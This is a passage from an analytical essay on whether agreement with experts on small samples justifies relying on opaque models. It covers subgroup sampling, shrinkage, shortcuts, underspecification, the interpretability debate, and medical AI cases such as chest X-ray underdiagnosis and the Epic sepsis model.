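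They also calculate a "resolution limit", the group size below which no disparity can be demonstrated. If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before anyone can show that the model treats it worse than average. This is because 35 applicants chosen at random would all be refused about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ = 0.025). This was not a concern for the Texas essay engine, at least for the groups that the state reported, since even the smallest gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points when agreement is 80%.

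### Guarantees for many groups at once

Kearns and colleagues point out that no imperfect model can treat every conceivable group equally, because it does badly on the group of people it gets wrong. They therefore check only groups that an auditor can define from a set of listed attributes. With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ᵈ possible combinations, but the required sample grows only in proportion to d ÷ ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept. Going from 10 attributes to 20 raises the number of combinations from about a thousand to about a million but only doubles the required sample.

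This improves on the earlier arithmetic less than it seems to, because Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population. They need this weighting to keep the statistics manageable. Claimants in temporary accommodation are 2% of the population, so their 35-point gap becomes 0.35 × 0.02 = 0.007. If the office allows a weighted gap of up to 0.01, the model passes.

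Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups, which often include the people a fairness check is meant to protect. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never fail, even if the model gets every member wrong. The weighting may also discourage institutions from collecting data, because if the office adds more claims from a badly treated group to its sample, the group's share rises and the unchanged model may fail a test it had passed. The weighting does roughly reflect how many people a gap affects, but it can't support the office's claim that it may rely on the model for everyone.

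*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a guarantee for models that give probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 60% chance of repaying a loan, about 60% do repay. A model can be calibrated for a group as a whole and still treat some of its members unfairly. Suppose half of a group has a 90% chance of repaying and the other half has a 30% chance. A lender that gives everyone 60% is perfectly calibrated for the group, but reliable borrowers do not get loans they should have received.

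Multicalibration requires the model to be calibrated, within a small error α, for every group in a large collection, such as all groups that four attributes can describe. The groups may overlap. If a combination of job history and savings in the collection identifies the reliable borrowers, the lender can no longer give them all 60%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that a developer can adjust any existing predictor to be multicalibrated without making it less accurate. The guarantee is relative to the recorded outcomes, so it doesn't correct biased labels.

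It also covers only groups above a minimum share of the population, γ. A first, rough bound in their paper puts a sufficient sample at about log(number of groups) ÷ (α⁶ × γ⁶), leaving out constants. This is not a practical estimate, because they later improve the bound and it describes a sample that is enough rather than one that is necessary. But as in the office's calculations, adding more groups raises the bound fairly little, while adding rarer ones raises it a lot. Squaring the number of groups only doubles the bound, while halving the share of the smallest group multiplies it by 64.

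### Sampling by group

The office can save a great deal of effort by choosing how many claims to check from each group, which is called stratified sampling. Suppose one large group files 86% of claims and 14 small groups file 1% each. A random sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 claims from each small group. If the office instead draws 200 at random from each of the 15 groups, it still checks 3,000 claims, and it has enough from every group to tell 90% agreement from 95%.

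The plain average over this sample would be misleading, because the small groups now make up most of it. If agreement is 96% in the large group and 80% in each of the small ones, the plain average is 81%. To find the rate for all claimants, the office has to weight each group's result by its real share:

0.86 × 96% + 14 × 0.01 × 80% = 93.8%

The overall figure becomes less precise because it now depends heavily on 200 claims from the large group. A compromise recovers most of the lost precision.

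| Design | Claims from the large group | Claims from each small group | Margin for the overall rate | Margin for a small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,580 | 30 | 0.9 points | 14 points |
| Equal numbers | 200 | 200 | 2.3 points | 5.5 points |
| Compromise | 1,000 | 143 | 1.1 points | 6.6 points |

Choosing claims by group reduces the required sample most when the office is worried about one rare group. Under Singh and colleagues' formula, a random sample would need about 10,000 claims to find a ten-point gap in agreement between a group that makes up 1% of claims and everyone else. If the office can pick claims by group, it needs about 260, including 161 from the rare group. The split is uneven because the method takes more cases from the group whose results vary more, which here is the one with lower agreement.

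Stratified sampling works only for groups that the office has recorded and that are large enough. A group that makes up 1% of claimants files 1,000 claims a year, so 200 are easy to find. A group that makes up 0.2% files only 200, and the office would have to take them all. The archive already holds caseworkers' decisions on old claims, so the office has to do little more than run the model on the extra cases. The same design is much more expensive for a hospital that has to pay a panel of radiologists to label each new image.

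The office also has to choose its groups before it looks at the results. Kutzner and colleagues advise choosing groups that suit the decision being studied. For a study of electric-car charging, they suggest that researchers may learn more by grouping people by access to a private charging point than by demographic category. For housing support, the groups might be claimants with irregular income, temporary accommodation or a recent change of household, because these circumstances affect how a caseworker decides the claim.

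### Borrowing strength across groups

When a group is still too small, statisticians often combine its result with those of other groups. They call this borrowing strength, or shrinkage, because it pulls extreme results toward the average. A simple version gives the group's own result a weight of n ÷ (n + k) and gives the remaining weight to the overall rate. Here n is the number of cases in the group, and k is the variance of a single case (0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475) divided by the variance of the true agreement rates across groups.

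The office doesn't know how much the true rates vary, so it has to estimate or assume it. The assumption matters a great deal.

| Group's own result | Estimate if true rates typically vary by 3 points | Estimate if they vary by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 (50%) | 90% | 70% |
| 36 of 60 (60%) | 76% | 63% |

If the model treats most groups about equally well, three disagreements in six claims may be mostly bad luck, and 90% is a sensible estimate. But shrinkage assumes that the small group resembles the others, and the office is trying to find out whether it does. The true agreement rate for claimants in temporary accommodation is 60%, but the narrower assumption raises their estimate to 76%, even though 60 cases had already shown the failure clearly. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average across many groups, but it makes an unusual group look more normal than it is.

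Ferrara and colleagues analyse small groups with a Bayesian method that doesn't use data from other groups by default. It starts from a prior, an assumption about the rates made before seeing any data. Their prior is deliberately vague, but an auditor can base it on past results instead. They acknowledge that even a vague prior is a modelling choice, and with six cases it still noticeably affects the answer.

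Adu Bonsu suggests three responses when an audit flags a group: collect more data, use shrinkage as an interim measure, or restrict the model's use until someone has investigated further. For a group that makes 200 claims a year, restricting the model would add very little work for the benefits office. A caseworker could decide all of them, and after a year the office would have 200 more labelled claims to test the model on.

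## Why an opaque model can fail outside the sample

Even a large sample with enough cases from every group describes only claims that the benefits office has already received. The office's fourth premise is that the model will treat new cases as it treated those in the sample. If next year's claims come from the same population as the sample, ordinary statistics support this premise without anyone needing to know how the model works. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) criticises how people interpret test scores, but accepts that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample of the same kind.

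The office took its sample from last year's files, and the form, the regulations or the claimants may have changed since then. To rely on the model for new kinds of claims, the office needs some idea, as it has with a human colleague, of how success on the old claims extends to the new ones.

### What right answers show about a person

Suppose a new caseworker correctly decides ten claims from taxi drivers, whose income varies from week to week. Her supervisor can expect her to cope with a claim from a fishing crew, although none of the ten claims involved fishing. To get the ten right, she almost certainly had to know that the regulations use average income over a period, and someone who knows that will apply it to fishing crews too. If she had misunderstood the rule, she would probably have made a familiar mistake, such as using only the latest payslip, and her supervisor would have seen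 it in the taxi drivers' claims.

Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this reasoning. An interpretation of a concept is any way of sorting examples into correct and incorrect uses of it. In theory there are a vast number of wrong interpretations, but people hold only a few of them. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short exam can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. A "keystone" set is a smallest set of questions that does this, so any person who answers all of them correctly must have the right interpretation. The same inference is safe for a model only if the model can't misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would.

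They then tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Someone who can define a rhyme scheme can normally use one, but models that had given a correct definition still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. They misjudged whether an example fitted the concept a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may do much better. But a lower error rate wouldn't justify inferring ability from a short exam unless the remaining errors also resembled human ones.

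A serious objection to the contrast with a colleague is that people understand human experts less well than they think. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending. The average was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Other participants had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding, and their averages were 3.22 for the judge and 3.03 for the algorithm. Explaining first also narrowed the gap for recruiters and radiologists.

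However, these experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision-maker, and the supervisor only needs to know the kinds of mistakes caseworkers tend to make. He can be quite wrong about what a caseworker is thinking and still know that tired people skip pages and that new staff confuse gross pay with net pay. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of research participants, makes the related point that researchers have spent years learning why people's answers go wrong and how to detect it, but need different intuitions for language models.

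### How people generalise from a model's answers

Without those intuitions, people may rely on the ones they have about each other. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from a model's answers. Participants in an online survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and moral philosophy.

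For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. When they did, the revisions were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict fairly well which pairs would lead to a revision (AUC 0.81). The researchers used BERT's predictions as a stand-in for human beliefs and compared them with the actual answers of eight language models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much.

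The second ranking is not very secure, because GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392, on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The result that all eight models share may matter more than their order. With wrong answers weighted so heavily, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people had about questions the model then got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means that people gave the models roughly a 60% chance of success on questions the models failed.

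Vafa and colleagues also show that a more capable model can make more mistakes when people use it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user knows this. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model can correctly answer everything the first can, and more. But a user who sees it solve a hard multivariable problem may also give it easier single-variable problems. It will then make more mistakes than the first model, which nobody asks to do calculus.

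No direct replication of the survey seems to exist, but other experiments have had similar results. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to human participants. ChatGPT solved 82% and the humans 67%, and ChatGPT did no worse on the problems that humans found hard than on the rest. But other participants, asked to predict ChatGPT's results, expected it to do worse on the problems that humans find hard.

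In a further experiment, participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a human and giving it to an AI, and saw after each one whether it had succeeded. Humans were better at one labelled type of problem (78% against 66%), and the AI was much better at the other (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to divide the work. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a neutral "black box", only 15% did. Each condition had fewer than 60 people, but institutions should worry that some participants saw the human-like AI do better at part of the work and handed over all of it.

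*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) concludes that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted an AI's choices in a series of decision problems, and their predictions were closer to humans' choices than to the AI's.

One newer result doesn't fit so well. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more,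 since a person who can't draw a simple diagram presumably can't draw a complex one. But bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may therefore apply human standards of difficulty to some AI tasks and not to others.

All these participants were individuals, mostly judging systems they had just encountered. A committee that approves a model has more time and a test report. But if the report contains only an overall percentage, the committee has to rely on its own expectations for the rest, as the participants did.

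### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the sample but not elsewhere. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) retell a standard example in *Machine learning in medicine*. A model separates photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly by detecting snow in the background. This works because the wolves in its collection stood on snow and the huskies didn't. Test photographs from the same collection have the same backgrounds, so the model classifies them all correctly, but it would miss any wolf on grass.

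The benefits office could have the same problem. Suppose 300 of its 3,000 sample claims came with a letter from an advice charity, and caseworkers granted 294 of them because the charity wrote letters only for people who qualified. A model that grants every claim with the charity's letterhead agrees with the caseworkers on 98% of these claims. Then the charity loses the staff who checked its clients and starts writing letters for everyone who asks. If only 60% of them qualify, the model's agreement with a careful caseworker on the new letters falls to 60%. A bigger sample from the archive would have made the letterhead look more reliable, because those claims were all made before the charity stopped checking.

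An institution's habits can also affect its data. Nurses and doctors tend to measure a patient more often when they are worried, so the number of measurements can help a model predict who will die. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may generalize to new patients but not to new measurement practices. A hospital that adopts such a model may therefore need to check that it works with both the hospital's patients and its measurement practices.

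### Underspecification

Sometimes the data fit a right feature and a wrong one equally well. Suppose that everyone in the office's archive whose income varied was also self-employed. One model responds to the variation in income and another to the "self-employed" box on the form. Both agree with caseworkers on 95% of the sample, and no test on the archive can distinguish them. Then a local supermarket moves its staff to irregular shifts. The first model treats them like other people with irregular incomes, while the second treats them like employees on a fixed salary. Which model the office has may depend only on the random numbers the supplier's computer used to start training.

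In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models did about equally well on ordinary test cases but behaved differently on stress tests, whose cases differ from the training data in a chosen way. For example, among models that look for diabetic eye disease, results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on ordinary test images.

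An institution that retrains its model, as Cambium did with the Texas essay engine, can't tell from high agreement with human scorers whether the new version treats unusual essays the way the old one did. The agreement shows only that the new version is as good as the old one on ordinary essays.

### Predictive multiplicity

Equally accurate models can also disagree about cases of a familiar kind, which is known as predictive multiplicity. If two models each match the caseworkers on 95% of claims, but never differ from them on the same claim, the models give different answers on 10% of claims. At the benefits office, up to 10,000 people a year could get a different result depending on which model the office bought, and the agreement rate would give no reason to prefer either result.

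In a September 2026 study, Adu Bonsu compared models that predict deaths in intensive care and also compared hospitals. Of the 208 hospitals in one of his databases, 145 had at least 50 patients in the test data. His vulnerability index, which combines disagreement between two models with the death rate, ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across those 145. He concludes that each hospital should run its own audit.

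That advice is sensible, but the study doesn't cleanly demonstrate predictive multiplicity, because the two models were not equally accurate. Their AUCs were 0.80 and 0.75, a wider gap than the 0.02 limit Adu Bonsu had set beforehand, as he acknowledges. The index also rises with the death rate, so a hospital with sicker patients can score higher even if the models disagree no more there than elsewhere. A hospital with 50 patients can also get an extreme score by chance. When he compared five models instead of two, the share of patient groups with a notable gap between some pair of models rose from 6% to 42%. Most of the largest gaps involved the most accurate model, usually paired with one of the two least accurate, so differences in model quality may explain many of them.

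*Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) compared models trained on patients from two institutions by having both sets of models score the same patients hour by hour. For a typical patient, the correlation between the two sets' scores was between 0.5 and 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for models trained at the same institution. In roughly one patient in seven or eight, the correlation was negative, so one set tended to show the patient getting worse when the other showed improvement. A doctor who saw only one set's scores would have no sign of this disagreement, although these figures alone don't establish that the two sets were equally accurate.

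### The dispute over interpretable models

One response to all three problems is to stop using opaque models for serious decisions, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She holds that interpretable models, which people can read and follow, are often just as accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful items such as the boxes on a form. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from a Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. If Rudin is right about forms, the benefits office may have had no reason to buy an opaque model.

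The philosopher Alex John London takes the other side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). As Hatherley and colleagues quote him, his charge of "lethal prejudice" applies only to a blanket preference for simpler models without "concrete assurance" that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. According to Yoon and colleagues, London also thinks that doctors' own reasoning is much harder to explain than people suppose. He would therefore put repeated, independent testing first, and he warns that an interpretation can mislead.

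Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy in a test doesn't guarantee benefit to patients. Doctors may ignore a model they can't follow, or misread its output. Some doctors don't seek the highest possible accuracy. In a study by Cai and colleagues, one participant was content with a tool that pointed to suspicious areas of an image, since the pathologist would examine them anyway. A less accurate model could therefore lead to better health if doctors use it better. This is plausible, but only comparing patients' outcomes could show how often it happens. The argument also has little relevance to the benefits office, where no caseworker interprets the model's output. There, an interpretable model would mainly help the managers who approve it and the auditors who check it.

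Rudin argues that a second program added to explain an opaque model's decisions can't be completely faithful to that model. If the explanation always matched the model, the office could use the explanation and discard the model. Hatherley and colleagues add that an explanation may be too incomplete to help. A program can highlight the part of a scan that influenced a diagnosis, but even if that part looks relevant, the highlighting gives a doctor who disagrees little reason to accept the diagnosis.

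These explanations may also serve some people worse than others. MIT News' *In bias we trust?* reports a 2022 study by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues, who tested two types of explanation model. Each is a simpler model that imitates an opaque one, and its fidelity is how closely its predictions match the opaque model's. On four datasets, covering outcomes such as deaths in intensive care and success in the bar exam, fidelity was often lower for disadvantaged groups, by as much as 21%. On the law school data, the gap between racial groups was 7%. Special training methods narrowed some of the gaps but didn't close them. An admissions officer who relied on the explanations could therefore be misled more often about some applicants than about others. A computer scientist not involved in the study put the estimated effect on people's decisions at around one percentage point, which is small for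 one applicant but adds up over many.

This evidence counts against adding explanations to opaque models, but not against Rudin's proposal, because a list of three rules needs no second model to imitate it. It also doesn't count against London's position, since he never asked for explanations.

### Where the two sides disagree

Suppose the benefits office has two models, an opaque one that agrees with caseworkers on 95% of claims and a readable one that agrees on 93%. After the regulations change, both have a fault that cuts agreement to 60% on a tenth of all claims. Correcting the fault returns each model to its normal rate on those claims.

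| | Overall agreement if nobody finds the fault | Overall agreement if someone corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 91.5% | 95% |
| Readable model | 89.7% | 93% |

If the office has no chance of finding the fault in the opaque model, the readable one is the better choice only when the chance of finding the fault in it is above about 55%. If tests have a 30% chance of exposing the fault in the opaque model, that threshold rises to about 86%. If tests have a 50% chance, the opaque model is better on average even if the office is certain to find the fault in the readable one. When the two models are equally accurate to begin with, as Rudin says they often are, the readable one is better if the office is at all more likely to find the fault in it. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether tests can cover the cases that matter and whether people who can read a model do find its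 faults.

Testing works well when someone can list how future cases may differ. A hospital that plans to buy a new type of scanner, for example, can test the model on images from it. But nobody would think to test the model on photographs of wolves on grass without first suspecting that the background matters. Yoon and colleagues argue that testing alone might never have revealed the model's reliance on snow, whereas anyone who could see which parts of the image it used would know what to test next. They also discuss a case that favours testing, in which Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial bias in the American health-care program without seeing inside it. Yoon and colleagues reply that seeing the program's reasoning would have made the bias much easier to find. The test that found it was certainly not routine, and it needed detailed health records that few buyers of software hold.

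London's comparison with drugs also fits some models better than others. Human bodies still work much as they did during a drug's trials, but a benefits office can redesign its claim form every year.

Experiments in which people inspect how a model works give mixed results. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained the wolf and husky model on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each photograph had influenced the prediction, only three trusted the model, and 25 mentioned snow. Showing people what a model uses can therefore expose a shortcut, even through the kind of after-the-fact explanation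 that Rudin distrusts. But snow is easy to recognise as irrelevant, and because the same students answered twice, some might have noticed it on a second look anyway.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its prices, and others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple calculation were better at predicting the model's prices. But people who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, perhaps because the extra information distracted them.

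The participants were members of the public who had a few minutes and saw one apartment at a time. The benefits office's managers would have weeks to read a model and could compare it with the regulations line by line. That is realistic for a list of three rules but much less so for a list of 300, which is readable in principle but perhaps nobody would finish.

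## Subgroup failures in medical AI and welfare systems

The benefits office and its failures are invented. Hospitals and welfare agencies have had real failures, but not all of them began with a model that matched experts on a small sample. Telling these cases apart requires knowing why people accepted each system, what went wrong, and who found the fault.

### How companies test imaging software

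In the United States, a company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that reads medical images. It can get clearance through a route called 510(k) by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reports that 924 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by June 2024 took this route, which doesn't require independent clinical data on performance or safety.

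Many companies compare their software with experts. In a standalone test, the company runs the software alone on a set of images and compares its answers with reference labels, often from a panel of radiologists. For example, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, quote an FDA summary for the program THINQ that mentions "comparisons to expert-labeled brain images". In a reader study, several radiologists read the same images with and without the software, and the company checks whether the software helped them.

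*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, shows how researchers build a reader study. It had 17 radiologists and 500 cases, half of them cancers. Including so many cancers means radiologists can read far fewer cases, but it makes some results look better than they would in practice. Suppose a program finds 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If half the patients in the test have cancer, 90% of the program's warnings are right. If one patient in 200 has cancer, as might happen in screening, only about 4% of its warnings are right.

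The samples are often small. Lin and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Only 323 summaries included a sample size, and the median was 300. These are called training samples in the abstract but only "sample size" in the main text, so the figure may not describe validation samples alone. If a company tests its software on 300 patients, half of them ill, a group that makes up a tenth of the patients will contribute about 15 ill ones. Even if the software finds all 15, it could be missing up to 18% of ill patients in that group.

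Samples are small partly because radiologists' time is scarce. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* describes a test at a London hospital trust of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The software read 5,042 scans and flagged 93. Radiologists reviewed those 93 and a random 107 of the rest, a compromise the researchers attributed to staff shortages and lack of funding. For some of their results, they assumed that the software was right about every unreviewed negative scan. But even if the radiologists had found no clots in the 107, the software could have missed clots in about 2.8% of the scans it didn't flag, or nearly 140 patients.

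Few companies test their software in use. Sivakumar and colleagues found documents for 717 radiology devices. Companies had tested 208 of them clinically, 56 with a human operator, and 33 prospectively (on cases collected after the study began).

### Missing results for subgroups

Only 60 of the 691 summaries that Lin and colleagues read reported performance separately for any subgroup. Of these, 49 did so by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. The share reporting any subgroup performance rose from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of later ones. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the public documents for 20 products approved in Japan. None gave the full age, sex and ethnic make-up of the product's standalone test, and 16 gave only the number of cases.

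Journal articles don't fill these gaps. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 published studies that validated commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 (14% of the total) also gave the product's results for such a subgroup. Just eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report subgroup results, and manufacturer funding made no clear difference. A single author selected the studies, which may have affected the count, but probably not enough to change the overall pattern.

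Walston and colleagues also calculated how badly a product could perform for a group without contradicting its overall result:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ (group's share of patients)

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the software finds. For Lunit Insight CXR, a widely studied chest X-ray product, it averaged 84%, and 47% of the patients in the studies were women. If every missed patient were a woman, the sensitivity for women would be only 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could be zero. Nothing suggests that the product performs like this, but a reader can't rule out these worst cases from the overall figure alone.

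### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The missing results would matter less if software that performs well overall always performed well for subgroups. Research on chest X-rays shows that it doesn't. In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues published a model called CheXNet, claiming "radiologist-level pneumonia detection" in the title of their paper. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a public reproduction of this model. (A longer version of their study appeared in 2020.)

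The model seemed to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist then reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. He labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and the researchers calculated a separate AUC for each group, which was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

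Four out of five of the collapsed lungs had already been treated with a drain, so treated patients dominated the overall result. The model had apparently learned to detect the drain, as the wolf and husky model had learned to detect snow. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Reporting results by age, sex and race might well have missed this, because the relevant subgroup was patients without a drain, and nobody had recorded who had one.

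Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for unlabelled subsets of this kind. They found another example in a model for hip fractures, whose developers had also claimed it performed as well as a radiologist. The model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. With so few cases, the true figure for subtle fractures could plausibly be below 80% or above 95%. Here the researchers had listed the types of fracture in advance and labelled each case, so they could find the weakness without first noticing a pattern in the mistakes.

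They also tried to find the subgroups automatically by grouping images into clusters according to how the model represented them internally. This worked for pneumothorax, where only 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters didn't separate the subgroups.

Later work has not solved the problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) says that the standard approach in medicine is still to divide cases by recorded attributes, which can't reveal failures caused by unrecorded features of the image. It also suggests that clustering may fail because developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so a network may represent the images it handles badly in much the same way as the others. *Beyond Metadata* (2026)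 adds that important failures don't always correspond to the information most readily available to developers.

The study of chest drains is strong evidence that a model can look as good as a radiologist overall but fail on an important subgroup. It tested research models, so it doesn't show that any hospital relied on one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say they can easily imagine a mistaken regulatory approval, but they don't report one.

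### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

A larger study by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, examined demographic subgroups. They trained models on three public collections with a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. Average AUCs were between 0.81 and 0.86. The researchers then compared how often the models labelled ill patients in each subgroup "no finding", an error that could delay treatment.

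In a large American collection called MIMIC-CXR, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It also happened more often to Hispanic women than to white women. In another collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the rates were highest among men and patients over 80. That result is less reliable, because the NIH test data contained only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people whose illnesses it is studying.

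A program had extracted the labels for these images from radiologists' written reports. No panel of experts had labelled them for the test. When other researchers compared the program's "no finding" labels with radiologists' annotations in one of the collections, CheXpert, it scored only 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) mention this difficulty in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, but their main objection is that the study's design can't separate bias in the models from bias in the data.

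They argue that differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. The models used one cutoff for everyone, so a model that learns that young patients are more often healthy will label more of them healthy, including some who are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had correctly argued that random error could not explain their results, because the groups with the most missed illness had the fewest false alarms. But a single cutoff would produce the same pattern.

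Bernhardt and colleagues also warn that the labels may repeat doctors' mistakes, which can make a biased model look fair or a fair one look biased, as with the benefits office's self-employed claimants. But it is hard to see how this could have created the gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. A model that spotted overlooked illness would seem to raise more false alarms for the groups in question, but their study found fewer. Biased labels in the test may therefore have hidden part of the gap. In any case, the delay harms an ill patient just as much whether the model learned its error from biased labels or from differences between age groups.

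A later study, which used radiologists' labels, is closer to the case of trusting a system because it agrees with experts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learns from X-rays and the text of their reports. On 666 X-rays, it detected three conditions about as well as three radiologists or better, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.94. But how often it missed illness varied much more between demographic groups than it did for the radiologists, especially between white men and Black women.

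An institution that looked only at the overall result would have had good reason to think the model equal to a radiologist. However, the size of the gaps is uncertain. If the 666 X-rays had the same racial mix as the collection they came from, only about 36 belonged to Black patients, and even fewer to Black women with a given condition. Yang and colleagues report p-values that are too small to be justified by so few patients, one of them about 10⁻²⁰⁶. These p-values probably come from comparing computer resamples of the same images. The results on larger collections are more persuasive evidence that gaps exist. One of these collections, a set of 5,323 X-rays from Vietnam, also has annotations from three radiologists, though it doesn't record patients' race. Yang and colleagues used it to compare the model with radiologists again and conclude that, overall, the model's gaps were consistently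 wider. In MIMIC, the rate at which the model wrongly declared patients healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

### The Epic sepsis model

Unlike these research models, the sepsis model that Epic Systems released in 2018 went into use at hundreds of US hospitals. Epic is an American supplier of electronic health records, and its model scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record. A doctor could probably have followed the calculation, so the model was opaque mainly because it was proprietary.

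*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) says that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without validating them on their own patients. Those hospitals would have had to rely on the developer's tests. Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of the model in 2021, and other researchers tested it elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

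Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the discrepancy with Epic's own results. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so its predictions may partly have reflected what doctors already knew. Epic had also tested the model against the wrong target, using labels that were not clinical definitions of sepsis. And the model didn't transfer well between hospitals.

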